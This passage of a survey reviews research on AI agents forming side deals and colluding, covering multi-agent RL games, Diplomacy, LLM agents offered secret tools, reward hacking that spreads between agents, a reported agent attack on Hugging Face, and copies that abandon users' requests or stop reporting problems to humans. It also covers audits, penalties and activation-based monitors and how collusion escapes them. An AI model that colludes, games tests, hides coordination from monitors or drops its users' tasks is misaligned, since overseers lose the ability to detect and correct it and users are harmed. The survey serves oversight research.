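A second game, Odd One Out, reverses the payoffs, so that a lone dissenter takes all 12 credits. If C always recommends the operation, A and B do best together when exactly one of them recommends the drug. If they used a shared coin to decide which one, they would average 6 each. Without a coin, and with both using the same odds, their best average is 4.5 each, which they get by recommending the operation three quarters of the time. This time the dilemma comes from greed, because each gains by recommending the drug whenever the other might not. Both therefore drift towards the drug, and C becomes the odd one out and takes everything. The result also depends heavily on which agent learns faster. Once A always recommends the drug, B gets nothing whatever it does and has no reason to change.

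Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games of this type, randomly drawing a lone dissenter's payoff for each of the two actions. They tried 11 fixed strategies for the third player in each game. An alliance dilemma arose in 54 percent of the games, and 12 percent of those games had a strict one. Dilemmas were more common when the third player was more predictable. The percentages depend on how the researchers drew the payoffs, so they aren't estimates of how often real AIs would face such a choice, but the problem clearly isn't limited to two hand-picked games.

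### Gifts and contracts

The Gifting game lasts longer and lets the players respond to each other. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. When nobody has any chips of their own colour left, whoever holds the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it.

If everybody discards, all three players finish with no chips and each gets a third of the prize. This is a subgame perfect equilibrium, because a gift only helps a rival. Two players who exchanged chips would each get half, but either could do better by accepting a chip and giving none back.

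To let agents make such exchanges safely, Hughes and colleagues added contracts. At each step, every agent can name a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents make matching offers, the program forces both to take the agreed actions. The agents learn what to offer the same way they learn to play, from the game's rewards.

| Players | What they learn | Shares of the prize |
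|---|---|---|
| Three learners without contracts | All discard | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Two learners and a bot that copies the first learner | The first learner gives chips to the bot | ½ for the first learner, ½ for the bot |
| Two learners with contracts and one without | The two with contracts exchange chips | ½ for each agent with contracts |
| Three learners with contracts | All compete for a partner | Keep changing |

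The copying bot shows that the learners could join an alliance but not start one, because two agents would have had to begin giving at the same time and continue long enough to learn that it helped them.

When all three agents could sign contracts, their rewards fluctuated as they competed to be in the winning pair. One would expect this in a game with an empty core. Agents that signed more contracts also tended to collect more chips.

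In another version, agents could break their contracts, but an agent that didn't do what it had promised within six steps lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize. Early in training, agents act at random and break most of their promises, so they would learn never to sign anything. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by making agents propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time during training. The agents first learned to sign contracts to discard chips, then contracts to exchange them, and eventually two agents shared the prize while the third got nothing. These alliances therefore needed both a penalty for broken promises and training that made agents propose contracts.

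A better learning algorithm wouldn't necessarily remove the need for such help. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that a gap between what independent learners achieve and what a central planner could achieve is normal equilibrium behaviour, so closing it requires different rewards.

### Teams under binding agreements

Bachrach and colleagues removed the problem of trust. Each of their five agents had a weight, usually around 6, and a team needed a total weight of 15 to earn a fixed reward. Three agents could usually earn the reward together and leave the other two with nothing.

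The researchers tested two ways of negotiating. In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepts, the deal is final. If anyone refuses, either another random agent makes a proposal or the talks end and nobody gets anything. In Team Patches, agents move around a grid with several coloured areas and announce how much they want. A deal takes effect when the agents standing in one area together have enough weight and their demands don't exceed the reward.

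The agents learned to negotiate better than two kinds of hand-written bot in Propose-Accept. In groups of five learners, an agent averaged 20.3 percent of the reward. A bot that replaced the learner averaged 17.8 percent if its target share was proportional to its weight, and 18.5 percent if its target was its Shapley value. The bots weren't very strong opponents, though, because they picked their teams at random and rejected half of the offers that exactly matched their target.

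Bachrach and colleagues then compared the learners' average shares with their Shapley values on 20 sets of weights. The two were close under both ways of negotiating. When some agents had much more bargaining power than others, the strong ones still got more, but the shares were more equal than the Shapley values.

The agents' networks were probably complex enough to work out their bargaining power, because an even smaller network learned to predict Shapley values accurately. Telling the agents every agent's Shapley value didn't change the pattern. Fully rational bargaining doesn't seem to explain it either. In one example, two agents each have 40 percent of the required weight and three each have 20 percent. With ten rounds of proposals, each strong agent would get 31.5 percent in equilibrium and each weak one 12.4 percent, which is slightly less equal than their Shapley values of 30 and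 13.3 percent. The most likely cause is that the agents were all learning at once, so each had to bargain with partners whose behaviour kept changing.

In Team Patches, starting position also affected an agent's share. The agent with the largest weight got much less if it started far from the coloured areas, because the others had time to make a deal before it arrived.

Agents can receive fair shares on average and still often be excluded. If two of three equally strong advisers, chosen at random, always pair up and split the fee, each adviser averages its Shapley value of a third, but each time one of them gets nothing. If the patient were one of the three, she would get nothing in a third of cases.

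Both studies used small networks and toy games. Each agent maximized only its own reward and had to discover cooperation by chance. A language model has been trained on text about alliances and can propose one in its first message, so it may not need the help that the Gifting agents needed.

### When the players enforce their own deals

Hughes and colleagues built the enforcement into the game, which suggests that a designer could prevent alliances by leaving it out. Later work in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players need each other's help to gain territory, makes that seem less likely.

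Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, took agents that had learned the game by imitating humans and then by reinforcement learning, and added a hand-written procedure that let pairs of agents agree on their next moves. The agents simulated the outcome of each possible deal and used Nash's bargaining formula to choose one. When deals were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't.

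When deals weren't binding, agents that broke them whenever doing so helped them won two to three times as often as agents that kept their word. Kramár and colleagues then gave the honest agents a way to retaliate. After a betrayal, an agent chose moves that maximised its own chance of winning minus the traitor's. When most players behaved this way, traitors won less often than the agents that punished them.

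Finally, the researchers pitted a traitor against six such opponents and tuned it to choose the best moment to break a deal. It kept more than 99.6 percent of its agreements. It typically waited until late in the game, when the others were too weak to retaliate, and won only 1.0 to 1.7 percent more often than they did.

The agents therefore kept their promises without a court or a program to enforce them. But retaliation was built in rather than learned, and it put the agents that carried it out at a disadvantage. Kramár and colleagues found that a group of such agents is only close to an equilibrium, so agents that continued to learn might stop punishing traitors.

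### Collusion that nobody agreed to

Research on pricing offers the clearest evidence that learning agents can sometimes form alliances without a contract. In a typical experiment, two programs set prices for rival firms, and each learns to maximise its own profit. The third party is the customer, who pays more if both programs keep prices high.

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) compared Q-learning programs that always faced the same rival with others that switched between three. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimated earnings for each action in each situation. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, keeping the same rival raised profits by an average of 0.27 over training.

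In a follow-up with a simpler learner, profits rose by 0.23 with one permanent rival but by only 0.05 with about three, an increase that could be due to chance. This somewhat supports Tirole's advice to keep relationships between supervisors and agents short, although Cahyono's language models often resumed colluding with a new partner.

Keeping the same rival raised prices even when the programs couldn't see each other's prices. The usual explanation for high prices, that each firm expects its rival to punish a price cut, doesn't fit this case because the programs had no way to punish each other. One possible reason is that the programs' estimates of what their prices earn rise together. When one program tries a high price, the other earns more at its own current price and so raises its estimate for that price. Only about half of the predictions that Arslan and colleagues derived from this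 explanation were correct.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) substantially reduced collusion between Q-learners by changing their rewards in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. Their guarantee covers collusion that depends on threats of punishment, so it wouldn't apply to programs that can't see each other's prices.

The learning method may also partly explain why agents didn't form alliances in Gifting. Arslan and colleagues applied policy gradient, the family of methods that Hughes and colleagues used, to train a small language model to set prices. The model didn't learn to collude, but Q-learning agents did in the same market. So if agents don't form an alliance under one learning method, that is weak evidence that they wouldn't under another.

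However, the pricing programs had an easier task than three players who must choose sides. Both firms gain from high prices, neither has to decide whom to exclude, and the customer can't tempt one of them away. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most of this research involves only two firms, while economic theory and lab experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder with more firms.

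### What has changed since 2020

No one seems to have repeated the Gifting experiments recently with modern agents. Much of the newer work on coalitions is about something else. In *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the coalitions are groups within a single team of StarCraft units fighting a common enemy.

*Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (Sharan and Adak, 2024) tests reinforcement-learning agents in a four-player game that John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and two colleagues designed around alliances and betrayal. The agents earned about half the maximum reward and still made illegal moves. But the researchers removed negotiation from the game and rewarded quick, legal moves, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the agents could have formed alliances.

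Newer forms of contract tend to require everyone's consent. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), agents agree to transfer rewards to each other under certain conditions, and any agent can veto the contract. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), promises bind only if every agent commits. Both methods help groups cooperate, but neither lets two agents shut out a third, because the third would refuse. A designer can therefore let AIs make commitments without enabling alliances against the patient, as long as the patient must also consent.

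Methods that encourage cooperation in general may not produce alliances either. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method that works with more than two agents. An agent using it gives extra weight to actions that benefit the others, and the weight is greater if the game has gone well for the agent so far. But the formula adds up the benefits to all the others. In a constant-sum game, that total always equals the agent's own loss, so the extra weight gives the agent no reason to favour one partner over another.

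In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), mutual cooperation remained uncommon even though agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could choose their partners. Knowing the others' identities favoured defectors, because they could learn to exploit one victim at a time, while cooperators had to learn how to deal with every other agent.

Reputation worked better in small groups. With the method in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents cooperated 73 percent of the time in groups of 10 and 34 percent in groups of 60, after the same amount of training.

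Even when learners don't form alliances, they could still gain by doing so. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) measured how much one or two players could gain by deviating from the outcomes that standard learning methods reach. The possible gain increased with the size of the game. A group of AIs that has behaved well under independent training could therefore change its behaviour once two of them can communicate privately or make commitments.

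The newest experiments train language models in groups. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained up to nine copies of a model to work as an organisation, with one acting as chief executive and hiring the others. All the copies received the same reward, so they had no reason to form alliances within the organisation, and the outsiders were the humans overseeing it.

The researchers tested how the model treated those humans as training progressed. It almost always refused to take harmful actions. At every stage, for instance, at least 99 percent of the copies playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But in two of three scenarios, an AI takeover and a cyberattack, the copies became less likely to report the problem to a human.

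Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, although their experiments don't isolate the cause. There is no sign that the copies agreed not to report. A patient who relied on one copy to report on another would still be worse informed, and a rule against side deals wouldn't help her. The researchers plan to test whether rewarding reports to outsiders would help.

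## Do language-model agents make side deals, and do they keep them?

A side deal between language models can fail because an agent refuses the offer, accepts it but does nothing to carry it out, or breaks the deal later. Researchers have mostly tested these three stages separately and with different models, so a high success rate at one stage is weak evidence of how many deals would survive all three.

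### Accepting an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents in four-player games a tool that would give them an advantage over their rivals. The tool was either a private channel to one other player or private strategic hints for the two of them. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and the agent could decline. An agent that accepted named a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

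Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 percent of the offers. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, but their refusals depended on the wording. These are the percentages of offers of the private channel that six of the models accepted:

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | With ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 0 |
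| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The neutral version still specified that only the pair would have access, but didn't call this unfair. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were just as sensitive to the wording. A test that only offers tools labelled as unfair can therefore make a model look safer than it is, because a real conspirator has no reason to add the label.

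The agents were also instructed to maximise their survival and points. Without these instructions, acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 100 to 24 percent for DeepSeek-R1, while eight of the other models answered as before. The offer also appeared to come from the game's designer. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that detail, most models still accepted the channel, but GPT-4.1 did so only 52 percent of the time. Some agents may have thought the tool was part of the official rules, and using it would then hardly count as a side deal.

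Accepting an offer doesn't guarantee an alliance, either. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 percent of the time. Claude always declined, so only 3 percent of the offers led to an alliance. Outside the experiment, GPT-4.1 could have asked another player after Claude declined.

### Acting on the deal

Zeng and Rudzicz used only four small models to test what happens after agents accept a deal. In Liar's Bar, one of the games, players put cards face down and say what they are. The next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. With a private channel, allies challenged 30.7 percent of the time instead of 97.6 percent, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About three quarters of their messages contained a pact not to challenge each other. The allies wrote these pacts themselves,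 whereas the hints told players to spare their partners.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, looked for collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate. Teams of agents scheduled hospital patients, divided up software tasks or arranged meetings. Everyone's official goal was to maximise the team's total score. In one test, for example, two of six agents formed the potential coalition. A group S colludes, by the paper's definition, if its choices lower the team's score by at least some amount Δ:

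F(x*) − F(x_S, x_−S) ≥ Δ.

Here F is the team's score, x* is what the team would do without collusion, x_S is what the group chooses and x_−S is what the other agents choose.

To see who benefited, Nakamura and colleagues calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. If each member of a pair has a regret of 1 point and each of the others has a regret of 4, the pair's advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. Another model also read the agents' messages and rated the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

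The main experiment gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with teams that had only a public one:

| Instructions to the pair | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose collusion rating rose by 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Same as everyone else's | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's own score | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row is weak evidence of unprompted collusion. If the channel made no difference, chance would produce an increase in about half of the models. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate. In one of their examples of an unprompted message, an agent suggests dividing up the tasks to avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary cooperation.

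Telling the pair to favour itself had a clearer effect, but agents that planned to collude often went on to choose harmless actions, a pattern Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across models, the correlation between how suspicious the messages were and how large an advantage the pair gained was slightly negative. An overseer who finds a plot in the messages still has to check whether the agents carried it out.

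Agents that collude sometimes lack the means to carry out their plan. In the hospital, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than groups made up only of departments, so an overseer with limited time should watch the agents that control the resources other agents need.

### Cheating that spreads without a deal

Agents can also join in misconduct without agreeing to anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass that test and to report any task they couldn't complete. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6-luna, and varied what agents could see of their teammates' work.

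Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of earlier work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4 percent of agents that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

This was imitation rather than a side deal, since no agent promised anything and the first cheater gained nothing when others copied it. When the cheater endorsed its method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, about the same as the 54 of 84 that cheated when it said nothing. A warning from an honest teammate reduced the number to 18.

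Imitation could easily look like a conspiracy to an outside observer. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In a Google DeepMind study described by the newsletter Import AI (2026), however, one of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems found a flaw in the grading system without prompting. The trick spread through a shared library of successful work and later through messages. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 9 percent of the agents dismissed the rules outright and another 5 percent were converts to cheating.

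### Which promises the models keep

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises of four models that each played France, one of the seven powers in Diplomacy, in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises and another checked them against France's next moves. These are the percentages of promises that the models broke:

| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
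|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 25.3 | 10.4 | 29.9 | 23.2 |
| Not to attack | 34.1 | 18.9 | 49.3 | 28.7 |
| To attack together | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| To support another player's units | 74.4 | 65.8 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Overall, Gemini broke 35.2 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 percent. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, even the agent tuned to betray its partners kept almost all of its agreements.

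Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. The judge counted a failure to act as a breach, and in the study's benchmark games 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid under the rules, with support orders causing particular trouble. The judges weren't fully reliable either. When Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50 messages several times, its ratings agreed 84 percent of the time.

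All four models were much better at keeping promises not to act than promises to act. A supervisor that agrees not to report a mistake is also promising not to act, so language models may keep this kind of deal best.

Friendly relations may also restrain strong players. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players couldn't talk, but by only 0.65 points when they could, a gap that could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies.

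Models may also become better at making alliances without becoming more loyal. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared single replies from three models with messages from human players. The models fell short in reassuring their partners, among other things, and training on messages from successful humans narrowed the overall gap. Because the study compared only single replies, it couldn't test whether the models kept their word.

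Deals may last longer when nobody can make a better offer. The alliances in Liar's Bar kept challenges low for the remaining 30 games, but the two outsiders couldn't tempt either partner away because they had no private channel and didn't know about the alliance.

All three agents can also make a deal at their principals' expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of a model, each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. The copies at first sabotaged each other, but copies of Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs. In several runs, they held a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' requests. The overseer might still welcome many of these truces, because the agents often cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in.

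### Groups that nobody wants to leave

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether agents settle into groups. The paper calls a division into groups Nash-stable if no single agent would rather join another group or work alone. The experiment used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B. For each of 200 questions, the agents took turns changing groups until no agent chose to move or 30 rounds had passed.

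The first theorem guarantees a stable division under several conditions. One is that agents misjudge a group's value by less than half the smallest difference in value between groups. In the experiment this limit was about 0.04, but the models' errors were between 0.14 and 0.22, so the guarantee didn't apply.

The second theorem depends on consistency, meaning how reliably an agent gives the same answer to the same question. Guo and colleagues estimated that each run involved five close decisions, with a consistency of 0.86, and ten easy ones, with a consistency of 0.98. Consistent agents reached a stable division 90 percent of the time. The theorem then gives a minimum probability of stability of

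0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 0.35.

The actual rate was 73.2 percent when the prompt led agents through a comparison of the groups' skills and costs, 58.4 percent when it gave a general instruction to reason step by step, and 41.8 percent when agents only stated a preference. The theorem didn't really predict these results, because the 90 percent figure came from the same experiment. The minimum falls to about 0.14 if that figure is replaced with the theorem's own lower limit.

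The rates also don't show that the groups were worth staying in. To value a group of k agents, Guo and colleagues average the group's best scores on three skills and subtract 0.15 × k^1.3 for coordination. They then divide the result equally among the members. By this formula, all six agents would do best alone. The first GPT-4 agent, for example, would get 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in any group. Yet in a run the researchers counted as stable, an agent working alone joined two others. The experiment therefore measured whether the models said they wanted to stay, not whether they could gain by leaving. Nash stability, like Nash equilibrium, also doesn't rule out that several agents could gain by leaving together.

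### How much the experimenters supplied

Most of these tests give the agents a motive to collude, a means, or both. Zeng and Rudzicz supplied a rivalry and a tool for collusion, and Diplomacy rewards alliances by design. Nakamura and colleagues supplied a channel but no motive, and found little beyond what chance could explain.

Anthropic tested whether agents would collude on prices with and without a private channel. Between three and eight agents set prices for the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

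Agents have also colluded outside controlled experiments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face while looking for ways to beat a test. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agents had created their own communication channels.

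Some of the agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. This doesn't fit a theory in which every member of a coalition has to gain, but it makes sense if copies of a model care about the same result. Anderson concludes from this and two other incidents, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe as a group.

A single incident can show that unprompted collusion is possible, but not how common it is. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many similar groups had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

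### Penalties and rewards for reporting

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) work out how the methods human institutions have long used against cartels and corruption might apply to AIs. Much of the evidence they cite comes from programs simpler than language models. For example, they describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which collusion between Q-learning programs nearly disappeared when above-average prices carried a large enough penalty.

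Penalties seem to deter language models only partly. When Zeng and Rudzicz added a threat of penalties to the ethical concerns, acceptance of the private channel fell from 95 to 51 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 81 to 42 percent for Mistral-7B. In Vaid's experiment, agents copied a teammate's cheat 96 percent of the time when its acceptance stood, and 68 percent of the time when they were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the teammate had been penalized.

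Penalties also depend on identifying the responsible agent. Idowu and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to tell which agent caused a pattern that several learned together, and that a developer can slightly modify a punished agent and release it as a new one.

Rewards for reporting can turn partners against each other, but the amounts are hard to get right. Suppose hiding a mistake is worth 5 to each of two AIs, and the patient pays 6 to the first one that reports it and fines the other 8. If the AIs can't pay each other, each does better by reporting. If they can, a report would cost the other AI 13 (the 5 it hoped to keep plus the fine), so it can offer up to 13 for silence. The patient would then have to pay more than 18 for a report. But at that price, the AIs could make a mistake on purpose, have one report it, and keep more than 10 after paying the fine. A larger fine doesn't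 help, because the reward has to rise by the same amount.

Idowu and colleagues warn of a similar scheme, in which agents take turns colluding and reporting. As in Tirole's model, the patient is better off if side payments lose value. If they lose half their value, silence is worth at most 5 + 6.5 = 11.5 to the AI that could report. To stage a mistake, that AI would have to pay its partner 16 for the partner to receive the 8 it needs to cover the fine. Any reward for reporting between 11.5 and 16 then prevents both silence and staged mistakes.

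A reward may also encourage false accusations, so someone has to check the reports. In the DeepMind study, some agents objected to the cheating without outside intervention, but nobody was actively monitoring the private tool for reporting grievances. Timing matters too. In Vaid's experiments, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the record didn't show whether the teammate's cheat had passed, but 82 percent did when the record marked it as accepted.

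### Audits, separation and mixed models

Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking the agents' claims each significantly reduced collusion. But catching one agent's cheating doesn't always deter others. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the shared record helps.

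Auditors can also mistake similarity for coordination. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name because they were copies of the same model, started at the same time. A monitor that treated matching choices as evidence of a deal would have wrongly flagged all 18.

Separating agents reduces their chances to make deals, but it also prevents them from warning each other. In Vaid's large networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when those agents stayed silent. Limiting what agents inherit from earlier ones may be safer. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those who hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 versus 32 percent.

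Mixing different models is another way to try to limit collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and colleagues (2025) in which collusion among language-model agents fell as the agents became more numerous and more varied. GPT-4.1 approached Claude Sonnet 4.5 without success, which shows how a single unwilling partner can block a deal. But a mixed group is only safer if some of its members refuse, and Cahyono found that collusion often returned after one of two colluding models was replaced with a model from another family.

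### Looking inside the models

Rose and colleagues tried to detect collusion from activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers to recognise collusion in committee discussions and combined the scores of all the agents in a group. They then tested the method on four models in other settings, including a blackjack game in which players cooperated through hidden signals. Claude Sonnet, given only the transcripts and examples from the committee discussions, caught 11 of 20 collusive games.

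The best way of combining the scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack game for every model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive game gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. However, no way was best across all the tasks, so an overseer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The method also requires access to the models' activations, which a patient who uses a company's AI through a website doesn't have.

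In these tests, the colluding agents had instructions to collude. The classifiers worked only partly in settings where collusion arose on its own, which is where an overseer needs them most. In one such setting, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so an overseer reading the transcripts would have found very little evidence of it.

Even a very accurate detector would mostly accuse honest groups if collusion is rare. Suppose it catches 95 percent of colluding groups and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones, which is consistent with an AUROC of 0.99. If 100 of 10,000 groups collude, it flags 95 of them along with 495 honest groups, so about five out of six accusations are false. Automatic penalties would then mostly punish legitimate cooperation. Idowu and colleagues suggest a graduated response, with closer scrutiny after a weak signal, restrictions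 on communication after an audit finds stronger evidence, and penalties only when confidence is high.

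## Can competition from a third AI protect the user?

An overseer who can't reliably detect side deals could rely on competition between AIs instead. If one AI adviser gains by hiding a fact, another with a different bias may gain by revealing it. Economists call this setting multi-sender persuasion, in which several informed parties, the senders, try to influence one person's decision.

### What one biased adviser reveals

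Suppose a drug has a 30 percent chance of working for a patient. An AI knows whether the drug will work but wants her to take it either way. In Bayesian persuasion, the standard model of this problem, the AI first commits to a policy for what it will say, and the patient knows the policy when she hears the advice. Releasing an AI with fixed weights is roughly this kind of commitment.

The AI's best policy is to recommend the drug whenever it works and in three sevenths of the cases where it doesn't. It then recommends the drug 60 percent of the time and is right in half of those cases, which is just enough for the user to follow the recommendation. She makes the right choice 70 percent of the time, the same as if she always refused the drug.

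Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a person with many such yes-or-no decisions and an AI that wants as many yeses as possible. If the right answers are independent of each other, the AI's advice does not help her. If the answers are related, she may get more of them right, but on average at most 1.5 times as many as she would without advice.

### When rival biases cancel out

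Collina and colleagues ask when several misaligned advisers are as good as one perfectly aligned adviser. In their model, the advisers all have the same information, and each commits to a policy for its conversations. The patient knows these policies, questions each adviser privately and then does what seems best for her. The advisers' payoffs depend on what she does, not on whether she declares them the winner, as in debate.

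The main condition is that her utility is close to a weighted average of theirs. Let u(a, y) be her utility from action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be adviser i's, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every possible set of facts

|sum of wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The number ε is the largest error in the approximation. It can be zero even if every adviser is badly biased, as in this example, which is not from the paper:

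| | Value of drug A | Value of drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Adviser 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Adviser 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two advisers | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Suppose the patient will take A unless someone shows her that B is better. Adviser 1 would lose 0.25 if she found out, so it keeps quiet. Adviser 2 would gain 0.35, so it tells her. The patient gains 0.05 from learning the truth, and the advisers' average gain is also 0.05. Because that average is positive, at least one adviser must gain when she learns the truth.

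Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. In every Nash equilibrium between the advisers, the patient's expected utility is at least U* − 2ε, where U* is her expected utility with a perfectly aligned adviser.

To prove this, take any equilibrium and let u be the user's expected utility there. Suppose one adviser switches to the policy of a perfectly aligned adviser. The user could ignore all the others, so she would get at least U*. If the new policy lets her work out her best choice, she will make that choice whichever adviser switches.

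Since this is an equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching. Each adviser's expected utility after its own switch is therefore no higher than before, and the same is true of the weighted average. With c added, that average is within ε of the patient's utility. It is at least U* − ε after a switch and at most u + ε before one, so

U* − ε ≤ u + ε, which gives u ≥ U* − 2ε.

The patient doesn't need to know the weights or which adviser has which bias. But she has to understand the advisers' policies and draw the right conclusions from what they tell her. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this and the advisers reaching an equilibrium are both strong assumptions. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, as it is with three debaters.

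Honesty can be an equilibrium even without the weighted-average condition. If two advisers both reveal everything, neither can keep the patient uninformed by changing its policy alone. The condition matters because it rules out equilibria in which all the advisers hide something important.

### Why the advisers must respond to each other

Opposite biases don't help if each adviser acts as though it were the only one. In an appendix, Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same points as the judge after a conviction and none after an acquittal, while the defence lawyer gets the same points as the judge only after an acquittal. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so the weighted-average condition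 holds.

If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts when given no information. The defence lawyer describes every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then thinks these defendants are equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and is assumed to acquit in a tie. This gives the judge an average of 5/3 points, no better than convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer.

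When the lawyers take each other into account, the prosecutor gains by exposing the guilty defendants whom the defence calls innocent, so the judge gets the full 2 points in every equilibrium. A patient who consults several AIs may therefore learn little if each AI's developer never considered that she would also ask other AIs.

### What a third adviser adds

A third adviser can't make the weighted-average condition harder to meet, because we can give it a weight of zero and leave the other weights unchanged. It makes the condition easier to meet if it has an interest that the first two lack.

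To put numbers on Collina and colleagues' medical example, suppose that each AI values the drugs as the patient does but adds 0.3 for its own manufacturer's:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A's adviser | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B's adviser | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C's adviser | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

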